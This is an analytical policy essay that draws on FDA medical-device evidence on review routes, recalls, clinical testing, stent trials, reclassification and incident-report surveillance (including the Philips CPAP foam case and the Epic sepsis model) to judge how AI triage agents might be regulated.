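OpenAI's approval rate can't show whether its review prevented harm. Medical devices are a better test because FDA has sent them through routes of different strictness for decades and publishes the recalls that followed. But simply counting each route's recalls has given misleading answers.

### Why most recalls come from the lighter route

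In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) checked how each device on FDA's list of its most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of 113 recalls, 71 per cent involved devices with 510(k) clearance and 19 per cent involved devices with premarket approval (PMA), the stricter route. These figures come from *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*, a summary by the National Research Center for Women & Families, where two of the three researchers worked.

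The 510(k) route's share of recalls depends on how many devices take it, which is almost all of them, as well as on how often those devices fail. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for all 28,556 devices that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
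|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Devices with a recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all devices with a recall | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Recall rate | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Rate of class I recalls, the most serious | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Devices cleared through the 510(k) route make up 97 per cent of the recalled devices but have a lower recall rate than PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues also allowed for time on the market, since a device from 2008 had many more years to fail than one from 2017. At any given moment, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first class I recall. Within nine years, about 32 per cent of PMA devices and 13 per cent of 510(k) devices would have been recalled.

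Strict review probably didn't make the PMA devices worse. FDA reserves PMA for the most dangerous products, and a fault that would be a nuisance in a powered wheelchair can be fatal in a pacemaker. PMA devices must also undergo studies after approval more often, and these can uncover faults that would go unnoticed in other devices. Device risk is the main confounder in any comparison of routes, and the confounding is too severe for either study to show which route works better.

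A fairer comparison would hold the risk class constant. Zuckerman and colleagues' data allow a crude attempt, because 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in class III, which is meant for PMA. The review that reports this, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* *and the European Union?*, also gives government counts of FDA's decisions from 2003 to 2007. Dividing the recalls by those decisions gives roughly:

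- 0.6 serious recalls per 100 clearances for class I and II devices that took the 510(k) route (67 recalls, about 11,900 clearances);
- 6 per 100 for class III devices that took the 510(k) route (13 recalls, 228 clearances);
- 12 per 100 for devices with an original PMA (about 21 recalls, about 170 approvals).

The calculation can't rank the two routes for class III devices, because the years don't match, many of the recalled devices must have reached the market before 2003, and 13 recalls are very few. But it suggests that the danger of the device affected recalls much more than the route did.

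Dubin and colleagues cite other studies that reached the opposite conclusion from theirs, with estimates that 510(k) devices had from two to nearly 12 times the recall risk of PMA devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* also found that studies of the two routes disagree. They may disagree partly because researchers count devices differently. When a maker changes a PMA device, it files a supplement with FDA, which treats the change as a modification rather than a new product. Dubin and colleagues suspect that an earlier study counted supplements as devices. That study reported nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, with a 0.45 per cent chance of a class I recall, while Dubin and colleagues found 310 PMA devices in ten years.

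The same problem would be worse for AI agents. If the model behind a triage agent goes through 20 versions and one is recalled as dangerous, the recall rate is 100 per cent per agent but 5 per cent per version. Recalls are also a poorer measure of failure for hosted software, because a company can correct a fault overnight without calling it a recall. The comparison of approval routes therefore applies poorly to AI agents.

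Research on supplements applies better to AI agents, because it concerns changes to a product that FDA has already approved. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 devices with PMA and their 10,766 supplements, an average of 29 each. Devices with more supplements were more likely to have a recall. In one well-known case, a change that Medtronic made through a supplement led to the recall of its Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire for implanted defibrillators. The study's main weakness is that popularity could explain the result, since a device that sells well for years will attract both more changes and more scrutiny. Some supplements may also have been made to fix problems. Even so, the result gives regulators a reason to worry about an approved agent that changes every month.

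### Devices that reached Europe first

For years, Europe let high-risk devices onto the market with less evidence than the US required. Both required proof of safety, but the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomised trial. If the extra evidence prevented harm, devices approved only in Europe should have done worse.

There is little direct evidence on whether stricter review makes devices safer. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, describe an exchange between the Boston Consulting Group and FDA. The consultants reported no difference in recalls between the United States and Europe for devices sold in both. FDA responded by pointing to 12 devices that had European approval but not its own. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and FDA judged that the other eight would not have met its standard of effectiveness.

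Neither side's evidence settles the matter. A device on sale in both places has also passed FDA's review, so its recalls are weak evidence about products that only Europe allowed. FDA chose the 12 cases itself, and a dozen failures can't establish a failure rate. A better comparison was difficult because the EU had no public database of when devices entered or left the market. The comparison is also weaker for software, because the same version of a hosted agent can reach both continents on the same day unless the company holds it back.

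### How many AI devices had a clinical test

Nearly all AI devices took the 510(k) route, but only some makers tested theirs clinically, so researchers can instead compare devices with and without clinical testing.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to read FDA's public summaries of 1,227 AI devices authorised up to July 2025, and found that 54 per cent of the summaries mentioned some clinical testing. The model's answers on this point matched those of human annotators about 81 per cent of the time, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. But Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a similar share, with a clinical study reported for half of the devices in their sample. For another quarter, the summaries stated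 that there was none.

The term "clinical testing" can cover very weak tests. Most of the studies that Windecker and colleagues found were retrospective, meaning that the maker ran the software on existing records, and only 2 per cent were randomised trials. Li and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of summaries described a prospective test, for which the maker collected new data, and that this share had barely changed over the years. The share of summaries describing tests at more than one site rose from about 20 per cent to over 50 per cent.

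The newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), uses a much stricter standard. It includes only devices that had been tested to see whether patients did better when clinicians used them. Three devices met that standard, or about 0.2 per cent. Software can find blocked blood vessels in old scans very accurately without getting anyone treated sooner. For a triage agent, the equivalent of the weaker test would be rating the urgency of old calls, and the stronger one would be checking whether callers with strokes reached hospital in time.

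### Do tested AI devices have fewer recalls?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and clinical testing might have found some of these errors.

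Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Validation could be retrospective, using existing data, or prospective. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective test and 2.0 for those with a prospective one. With so few devices, it is hard to tell whether the prospective tests added anything.

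The recalls also came early, with 43 per cent in the first year after clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Many AI devices are too new to have had later recalls, which could make recalls seem to come earlier than they do. After allowing for this shorter follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall within a year, 6.5 per cent within three years and 8.2 per cent within five. The risk in the first year was still about twice the yearly average over the next two. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would be much like the expiring permission that would suit approval in stages.

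Sales are a confounder. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls and 99 per cent of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch too soon. But a fault is also much more likely to be found in a device used in 3,000 hospitals than in one used in three hospitals. The study adjusted for whether a company was public but not for how widely hospitals used each device.

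The study also didn't adjust for hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did, in an analysis of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

| Type of device | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
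| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but devices with hardware had almost six times the rate of software alone. If untested devices contain hardware more often, that could explain part of the first difference. Suppose clinical testing has no effect on recalls, and 12 per cent of devices with hardware and 2 per cent of software products are recalled. If 40 per cent of untested devices contain hardware, but only 15 per cent of tested ones do, the recall rate will be 6 per cent for untested devices and 3.5 per cent for tested ones.

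After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other features, the link with testing became much weaker. In their model, one typical device with no reported problems had a 3.7 per cent chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study, 4.9 per cent without one and 5.4 per cent if the information was missing. The uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the differences between them. Their conclusion that missing information raises the risk rests on a lenient standard of evidence, an 80 per cent probability that the effect is in that direction.

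The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect that the study set out to measure. The model adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch, but poor testing may lead to recalls by causing those same problems. The true effect of testing on recalls could therefore be larger than the adjusted figures suggest, though perhaps smaller than Lee and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues examined incident reports instead of recalls. At any given time, devices with clinical testing were 57 per cent less likely to have their first report (plausible range 25 to 76 per cent). This estimate has the same problem with sales. The reports are also incomplete, and Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

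They also looked at the older devices that makers had used for comparison to get clearance. If the older device had a history of recalls, the new one was about 6.5 times as likely at any given time to have its first incident report. This could be because 510(k) clearance lets bad designs pass from one product to the next. But it could also happen without any inherited fault, because the same company often makes both devices, and a large company with many customers, such as a maker of popular scanners, will tend to collect reports about both.

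All three AI studies are closer to a triage agent than research on implants is, but they mostly concern software that helps specialists read images. Radiology makes up 78 per cent of the cleared devices in the 2026 count. A radiologist can overrule a bad reading, but a man at home with chest pain has nobody to overrule the agent. The studies also treat testing as a one-time event, which doesn't suit an agent whose model keeps changing. Ren and colleagues found that devices with reported problems in how people used them had about three times the risk of recall, although the range of uncertainty was wide. That pattern probably applies to agents too, and repurposing an agent is an extreme form of such a problem in use.

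### What longer trials of heart stents were worth

Stricter review costs more money. According to the trade publication HealthLeaders, Zuckerman and colleagues cited estimates that FDA spent $18,200 on the average 510(k) review and $870,000 on the average PMA review. Device makers spend far more than the agency. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which found average costs of $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for PMA. Stricter review also makes patients wait longer for products that turn out to be good.

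Grennan and Town tried to weigh these costs against the benefits for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. They used monthly data on prices and use from 2004 to 2013, covering 372 US and 416 European hospitals. The average European market had 39 stents on offer and the US had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. But companies had published a clinical trial before launch for only a fifth of the stents entering Europe, compared with about 86 per cent of those entering the US. The typical stent had data from 280 patients when it entered Europe and 1,313 when it entered the US.

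Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still running trials for the FDA. European doctors' use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, which would be expected if doctors were learning from the trials and valued what they learned. Neither happened with stents that weren't in US trials. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors learned a lot from trials and almost nothing from everyday use. They thought doctors learned so little from everyday use partly because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' results.

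Their model describes how doubt about a new stent shrinks as testing continues. If T is the number of months of testing beyond what Europe required, the remaining uncertainty σ is given by

σ² = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_A²)

where σ_Q is how much stents vary in quality, σ_EU measures the noise in the European tests and σ_A the noise in one month of US trials. With the estimated values, this becomes roughly σ² = 1 / (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6T). Each extra month adds the same amount to the bottom of the fraction, so it removes less doubt than the month before.

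| Testing | Uncertainty (σ) | Share of examined patients who get a stent | Average shortfall per stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European tests only | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 more months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 more months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 more months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| 24 more months | 0.12 | 29.7% | $252 |

The last column shows the monetary value of the gap between what doctors expected from the stent they chose and what it delivered. Doctors are more likely to choose a stent when they overestimate it, so on average the chosen stent performs worse than they expected. Better evidence narrows this gap.

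The model weighs these gains against trial costs of $1.6 million per month, the delay for patients, and the loss of stents that companies no longer find worth launching. The best balance was 16 or 17 months of testing beyond the European requirement, which would raise the total benefit to patients and companies by about 4 to 6 per cent compared with Europe's rules. US policy was close to this optimum, with an average delay of ten months for all stents and 17 for the more advanced ones that release a drug. European doctors could read the results of American trials, and including that free information in the model reduces the gain from stricter European rules to about 1 to 3 per cent.

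Surveillance after sale could bring a larger gain. If data from everyday use were as informative as a trial and cost nothing, the best policy in the model would require no more testing before sale than Europe does. The total benefit would be 15 to 18 per cent higher than under a policy that relies only on testing before sale. Grennan and Town estimate that the upper figure is worth about $576 million a year in the US. This is the strongest quantitative support for the exchange that FDA is considering for generative AI, but it depends on surveillance that did not exist for stents. With weaker surveillance, the best policy in the model again requires longer trials before sale.

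The most serious confounder in these results is that companies chose the better stents for US trials. Grennan and Town respond that the two groups differed in average quality at launch, but the quality of both was about equally uncertain, so doctors had as much to learn about the stents that weren't chosen. This is reasonable, but companies may still have promoted the chosen stents harder in Europe as their US launch approached. The study also can't measure the value of basic safety testing, because every stent in it had passed some.

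Three features of the stent model transfer poorly to a triage agent. First, a stent stays the same while evidence accumulates, but if an AI provider replaces its AI model every four months, a 16-month trial will produce results for a version that has since been replaced four times. Second, the benefit comes from cardiologists who follow the research and change what they implant, whereas someone asking a chatbot about chest pain won't have read the trial. Third, a doctor can choose another stent, but a clinic's visitors get whichever chatbot the clinic has installed. A regulator or hospital would have to act on the evidence for them.

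The model is more useful for showing how the value of extra testing depends on its quality. When Grennan and Town made each month of trials five times as informative, the best additional testing time fell to between 9 and 12 months and the gain in total benefit rose to about 13 to 15 per cent. When they made each month a fifth as informative, extra testing was worth almost nothing, however long it lasted. A maker can run thousands of test conversations with an AI agent in a day, so a month of testing could be much more informative than a month of device trials. But if the invented patients in those conversations describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do, extra testing may be worth almost nothing.

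### What happened when FDA relaxed its rules

FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower risk class, and Rogers used these changes as a natural experiment. He compared each affected type with similar types that stayed in the same class, before and after the change, which removes any fixed difference between them. This is a stronger design than comparing devices that went through different review routes, because the same type of device appears under both sets of rules.

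His data include 12 types of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, that FDA moved on its own initiative from class III to class II, which let their makers use the 510(k) route instead of PMA. Patents and new device submissions then rose by roughly 140 to 340 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The number of new companies entering each market rose by 600 per cent, from a very low base of one every ten years. Companies with the least experience of FDA increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced. This suggests that small newcomers had probably borne most of the burden of strict review.

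Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious incident reports for these devices, but this isn't proof of safety. His preferred comparison pointed to a sizeable rise in hospitalisations, and with only 12 types of device, the study could easily miss a real increase.

He also studied devices, such as ventilator tubing, that moved from class II to class I and so mostly no longer needed review before sale. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72 per cent, and the prices of medical procedures that use the devices fell by 32 per cent. Reports of hospitalisation fell by 61 to 71 per cent, and patents were about twice as likely to emphasise safety.

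Rogers argues that devices became safer with less review because their makers faced more legal liability. In the 1990s, makers of many class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA's rules. They lost this defence when their devices moved to class I, so they had more to lose if a device injured someone. Safety improved more among companies with more assets, which fits Shavell's argument that a company with little money has less to fear from a lawsuit. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check that their devices are safe.

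The incident data are the weakest part of this study. Fiedler pointed out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier draft, that FDA's database began to include new kinds of reports during the 1990s, including manufacturers' reports from 1996. Many of the moves to class I happened around then. If the database recorded few incidents before the moves and many more afterwards, the earlier years are a poor guide to how the two groups would have compared without the moves.

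Rogers could link 15 types of device to insurance claims. For those types, reports also fell per procedure, so a drop in use can't explain their decline. He also points to a later change, in 2015, when the makers had no legal defence to lose and safety didn't improve. He takes this as evidence for the liability explanation and against a reporting problem. But the database had stopped expanding in this way long before 2015, so we would expect the same result if Fiedler is right.

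Rogers says that his estimates apply only to devices that FDA already considered relatively safe, because those were the ones for which it relaxed the rules. On average, serious incidents became a larger share of all reports when FDA relaxed the rules for a newer type of device, and a smaller share when the type was older. The effect changed direction about 30 years after the technology first appeared for moves from class III to class II, and after about 63 years for moves from class II to class I.

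By that measure, triage agents built on language models are decades too young for lighter review. The same number of years probably shouldn't apply to agents, since a popular one can have more conversations in a month than some devices have uses in a decade. Rogers's explanation, that lighter review is safer once people know how a product fails, is still relevant. Frequent updates make that knowledge harder to build up, since each new model may fail in ways the last one didn't. The liability argument is also weaker for agents, because the victim may never learn that the software was at fault.

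### Does the quality of review predict safety?

Every AI device in the three recall and incident studies had passed FDA review, so the existence of review can't explain why some did worse than others. Clinical testing might explain some of the difference, since clinically tested devices had fewer recalls or incident reports in all three studies. But the studies drew on the same FDA list, so they aren't independent, and differences in hardware and sales account for an unknown part of the gap. The type of review route is a worse guide to safety, partly because even PMA doesn't guarantee good evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite a finding that only 27 per cent of the studies behind PMA for heart and blood vessel devices were randomised.

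The quality of the evidence that a review demands probably predicts a product's safety, but passing a review predicts little by itself. Researchers have measured what makers tested but not how carefully FDA staff examined it, so nobody knows how much more careful review improves safety beyond what better testing does. The size of the effect is also uncertain, and for an AI agent it would apply only to versions that behave like the one the maker tested.

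## Does surveillance of devices find failures in time?

Letting an AI agent launch on less evidence is safe only if somebody notices when it goes wrong. For medical devices in the US, noticing failures depends mostly on incident reports to the FDA. Researchers have checked how many failures these reports capture, how late they arrive and whether anyone acts on them. They found that the system works poorly, and worse for software than for hardware.

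### From an injury to a recall

Suppose a hospital uses cleared software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software puts a man with a torn artery near the bottom of the queue, and he dies after waiting four hours. For surveillance to find this failure, a nurse or doctor first has to suspect the software, though the crowded waiting room is a more obvious explanation for his death.

Someone then has to report the death. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals, in which about 45 per cent had come across an adverse event involving a device and about 17 per cent had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely. The 17 per cent includes anyone who has ever reported even one event, so staff probably report a smaller share of events than these figures suggest.

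The manufacturer next decides whether the event meets FDA's definition. This decision matters because manufacturers file more than 95 per cent of the reports in MAUDE, FDA's public database, according to RAPS. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to conclude that its product played no part, though it may also honestly believe that the waiting room caused the event.

FDA received about 3 million device reports in 2022, according to an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. Around 2010, FDA had about 20 people reviewing reports, and a former analyst told the reporters that a huge number went unread. FDA says its staff read every complaint, but did not say when. The shortage of readers need not last, because language models could now do much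 of the sorting, as Li and colleagues showed with FDA's device summaries.

Even a clear pattern of failures leads to a recall only if someone starts one. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of which manufacturers started voluntarily. FDA officials told GAO that FDA cannot make manufacturers follow its advice on how to carry out certain recalls.

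An injury counts towards a pattern only if it gets past four steps: suspicion, a report by the hospital, a report by the manufacturer and recognition at FDA. If half of the injuries that reached each step got past it, about six in 100 would count. With an agent that people use at home, nearly all injuries could be lost at the first step.

### Reports that miss the deadline

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between the date manufacturers said they had learned of an adverse event and the date FDA received their report. It covered 4.4 million reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. The legal limit is normally 30 days.

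| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (BMJ Group), states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. The total is that high only if it includes reports without a usable date. About 600,000 reports were late according to the manufacturers' own dates, and 1,004 of those concerned deaths.

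Reports about class III devices, which have the strictest review before sale, were late most often. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 per cent of those about class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for class I. Strict review before sale evidently doesn't guarantee prompt reporting afterwards.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies can apparently meet the deadline. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. Its spokesperson told MedTech Dive that BD had found the events by reviewing 2 million service records after an FDA inspection, and that they were not delayed customer complaints. If so, the records already contained evidence of malfunctions, but nobody had searched them for it. Evidence of an AI agent's failures could easily go unnoticed in its conversation logs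 in the same way.

The true share of late reports could be higher than the study found. ProPublica found that FDA tells manufacturers to replace the date they first learned of a problem when they file a follow-up report. In a review of more than 100,000 complaints from two dozen large companies, that date had changed in one in five. A report that arrived years late can therefore appear on time in the public database, although FDA keeps the earlier versions.

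Everhart and colleagues recommend more warning letters and follow-up enforcement. But the number of warning letters FDA sent to device makers fell from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022, according to ProPublica.

### Why the reporting form suits software badly

Few reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, concern standalone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about such products among 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Hospitals had less of this software then, and some of it may have been very safe. But without usage figures, nobody can tell whether a product with few reports is safe or its problems went unreported.

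In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two are especially bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

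The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32 per cent gave no date. Location is also missing from 90 per cent of reports about other devices, but location matters more for AI, which can perform well in one hospital and badly in another.

The recorded severity is also a poor guide to the danger. Two reports, both about the glucose monitor, were classed as deaths, but in each the text either described the death as unrelated or gave no sign that the device was involved. Another report recorded an injury after heart-scan software missed a problem, and the maker traced the miss to a human analyst's mistake. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Ranking products by the number or severity of their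 reports would have put this system near the bottom.

Better record-keeping would fix some of this, but the form covers only one event and one malfunction, while errors in prediction often show up only across many patients. Suppose a triage agent tells 1,000 callers with mild chest pain that their risk of a heart attack is about 2 per cent and that they can wait for an appointment. If 80 of them have heart attacks, instead of the expected 20, the estimate was badly wrong. But no single case would show the error, because to each family the heart attack would look like the rare event the agent had warned about.

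Some failures produce no event. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no reason to report a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA never hear that the product doesn't work.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar answers. That check would suit a language model well because a maker can run it without waiting for anyone to get hurt, but it would miss an agent that is consistently wrong.

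A study of 903 AI devices by Ren and colleagues offers a test of whether incident reports warn of a recall. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices published through regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Sixteen devices appeared in both, and eight of those had been recalled. A report is therefore worth taking seriously, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. In some of the 22 recalls, manufacturers may have found the fault through their own checks before anyone reported it, and the researchers' search by product name could have missed some reports.

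### Philips and the crumbling foam

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing during the night. A CPAP machine keeps their airway open by blowing air through a mask. Around 2008, Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, began putting foam in its breathing machines to make them quieter. The foam could crumble in heat and humidity, and users could inhale the particles and the chemicals it gave off.

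ProPublica and the *Post-Gazette* reconstructed what happened next from company records, FDA documents and interviews. Fortune (2022) also reports the customer's 2015 warning, which FDA inspectors found in an email.

- 2010: Philips found foam particles in a machine that a customer had sent back. It did not tell FDA.
- 2014: By the end of the year, Philips had more than 500 complaints of particles, dust or contamination.
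- 2015: A customer appeared to warn Philips that the foam could degrade. After complaints in Japan, the company repaired ventilators there but kept using the foam elsewhere.
- 2016: The first known tests for the company found that the foam was degrading.
- 2018: A Philips engineer sent the foam supplier photographs of disintegrating foam and described a potential safety concern.
- 2019: Philips opened a formal investigation.
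- 2020: Internal evaluations found that the foam and its chemicals could cause life-threatening injury or permanent impairment.
- 2021: Philips told FDA in April that it intended to act, and announced a recall in June.

The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide. The reporters counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips had withheld from the FDA over 11 years. Philips said it had judged complaints case by case and had not believed it needed to report them. It maintains that it learned of the problem's potential significance only in early 2021.

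FDA had some warning too. According to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), the company sent the agency 30 reports about foam breakdown between 2011 and April 2021. Eight came from the US, and none mentioned an injury. That was about three a year among millions of reports, so an analyst could understandably have missed them. But the reporters found hundreds of other reports of contamination, including black powder inside a ventilator, and no sign that FDA acted on any of them. FDA replied that such debris could have come from outside the machines.

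After the company alerted FDA, the number of reports rose sharply. By September 2023, the agency had more than 116,000 reports linked to the foam, including 561 of deaths. The foam had been in the machines for years, so a sudden rise in danger can't explain most of this increase. People had learned from the recall what to suspect and where to report it, so reports that should have led to the recall came after it.

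It is still uncertain how many people the foam harmed, because the reports don't establish what caused each illness. Philips later said that tests on the DreamStation, its popular sleep apnoea machine, and similar devices found chemical emissions within safety limits, but three experts who reviewed test results for the reporters disputed this. The delay matters more for judging surveillance. Philips had reason to investigate by 2015 at the latest, and people kept using the machines for another six years.

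This fault could be found without sophisticated data, because users could see the particles, and a returned machine and a laboratory test were enough to identify the source. The company knew about the fault but failed to respond adequately. An AI company could make a partial repair like the one in Japan by adding a corrective instruction only for the hospital that complained, leaving every other customer with the fault.

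Philips was slow to face legal consequences. In April 2024, a US court imposed a settlement that restricted production at several Philips sites and required a plan to help patients (FDA, 2024). Darroch (2026), in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, reports that Philips settled a mass claim by users for €1.1 billion, without admitting liability, and later reached an agreement in principle with the US justice department in November 2026. That agreement came 16 years after the first complaint. The month before, a Dutch court had rejected shareholders' demand for an inquiry into claims that executives responded too late, according to Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026).

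The penalties are large enough to make other companies take them into account. But a manager deciding this month whether to report a complaint may have left the job long before any penalty comes.

### Ordering a study instead of waiting for reports

Section 522 lets FDA order a manufacturer to study a device without waiting for complaints. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and start the study within 15 months. FDA can require up to 36 months of surveillance, or longer in some cases, such as when the manufacturer agrees.

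If a manufacturer fails to carry out an ordered study, the law treats its device as misbranded, and FDA can seek fines or go to court to seize the product or stop its sale. But in the Philips case, FDA warned that some people would face significant risks if they stopped using a recalled machine without an adequate alternative.

This timetable would be too slow for a triage agent. If a manufacturer took the full 15 months to start and then collected data for three years, the results would arrive more than four years after the order, perhaps a dozen models later. To be useful, an order would have to require early results for each version, and the manufacturer would have to explain in its plan how it will learn what happened to the callers.

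Continuous surveillance through hospital records would be faster than a series of separate studies, and FDA has wanted it for years. In 2016 the agency gave $3 million to a nonprofit consortium, whose members include device makers, to start a national system combining medical records, insurance claims and device registries. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the system was still not in place. The consortium said that it had never received enough money and that an active system would need as much as $50 million a year. Any proposal to replace evidence before sale with monitoring afterwards therefore needs a way to pay for the monitoring, since even this modest plan stalled.

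### Shorter deadlines in Europe

European law gives manufacturers less time. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* sets out the deadlines in Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation:

- two days for a serious threat to public health;
- ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

These limits would have made little difference in a case like Philips. A deadline matters only once a company accepts that an event is reportable, and Philips had decided that most of its complaints were not.

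The Regulation also requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices throughout their use, and to write periodic safety reports for those in class IIa and above. This may be more valuable than a short deadline, because the manufacturer has to look for problems. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that a European Commission working group expects continuous performance monitoring for AI devices. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group's guidance, unlike the Regulation, isn't binding. FDA's comparable guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

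The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including emergency triage systems and many AI medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider must have a monitoring plan and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. For AI that is itself a medical device, this reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. If an agent harms a patient, the harm would therefore usually be reported under the Medical Device Regulation if the agent is a device, and under the AI Act if it is a high-risk system outside device law.

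Under the Act's original text, these duties would apply to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Companies may also struggle to find good methods for the monitoring these laws require. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on how to validate AI agents. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time, compared with 105 on how well agents behave in tests.

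### What outsiders found in the Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the record systems that many American hospitals use, and its sepsis model came with that software. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model, though FDA had not reviewed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital found its weakness by checking it against their own patients.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with whether patients developed sepsis. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. They reported a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic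 had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At the alert level tested, Epic's sepsis model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom clinicians have not treated with antibiotics in good time, but the patients of this kind that the model flagged made up just 7 per cent of all those with sepsis. Epic objected that the analysis did not reflect the tuning hospitals do before using the model. The results also came from a single hospital, and others may have had better ones, but Epic's customers had no easy way to know because few had published a check of their own.

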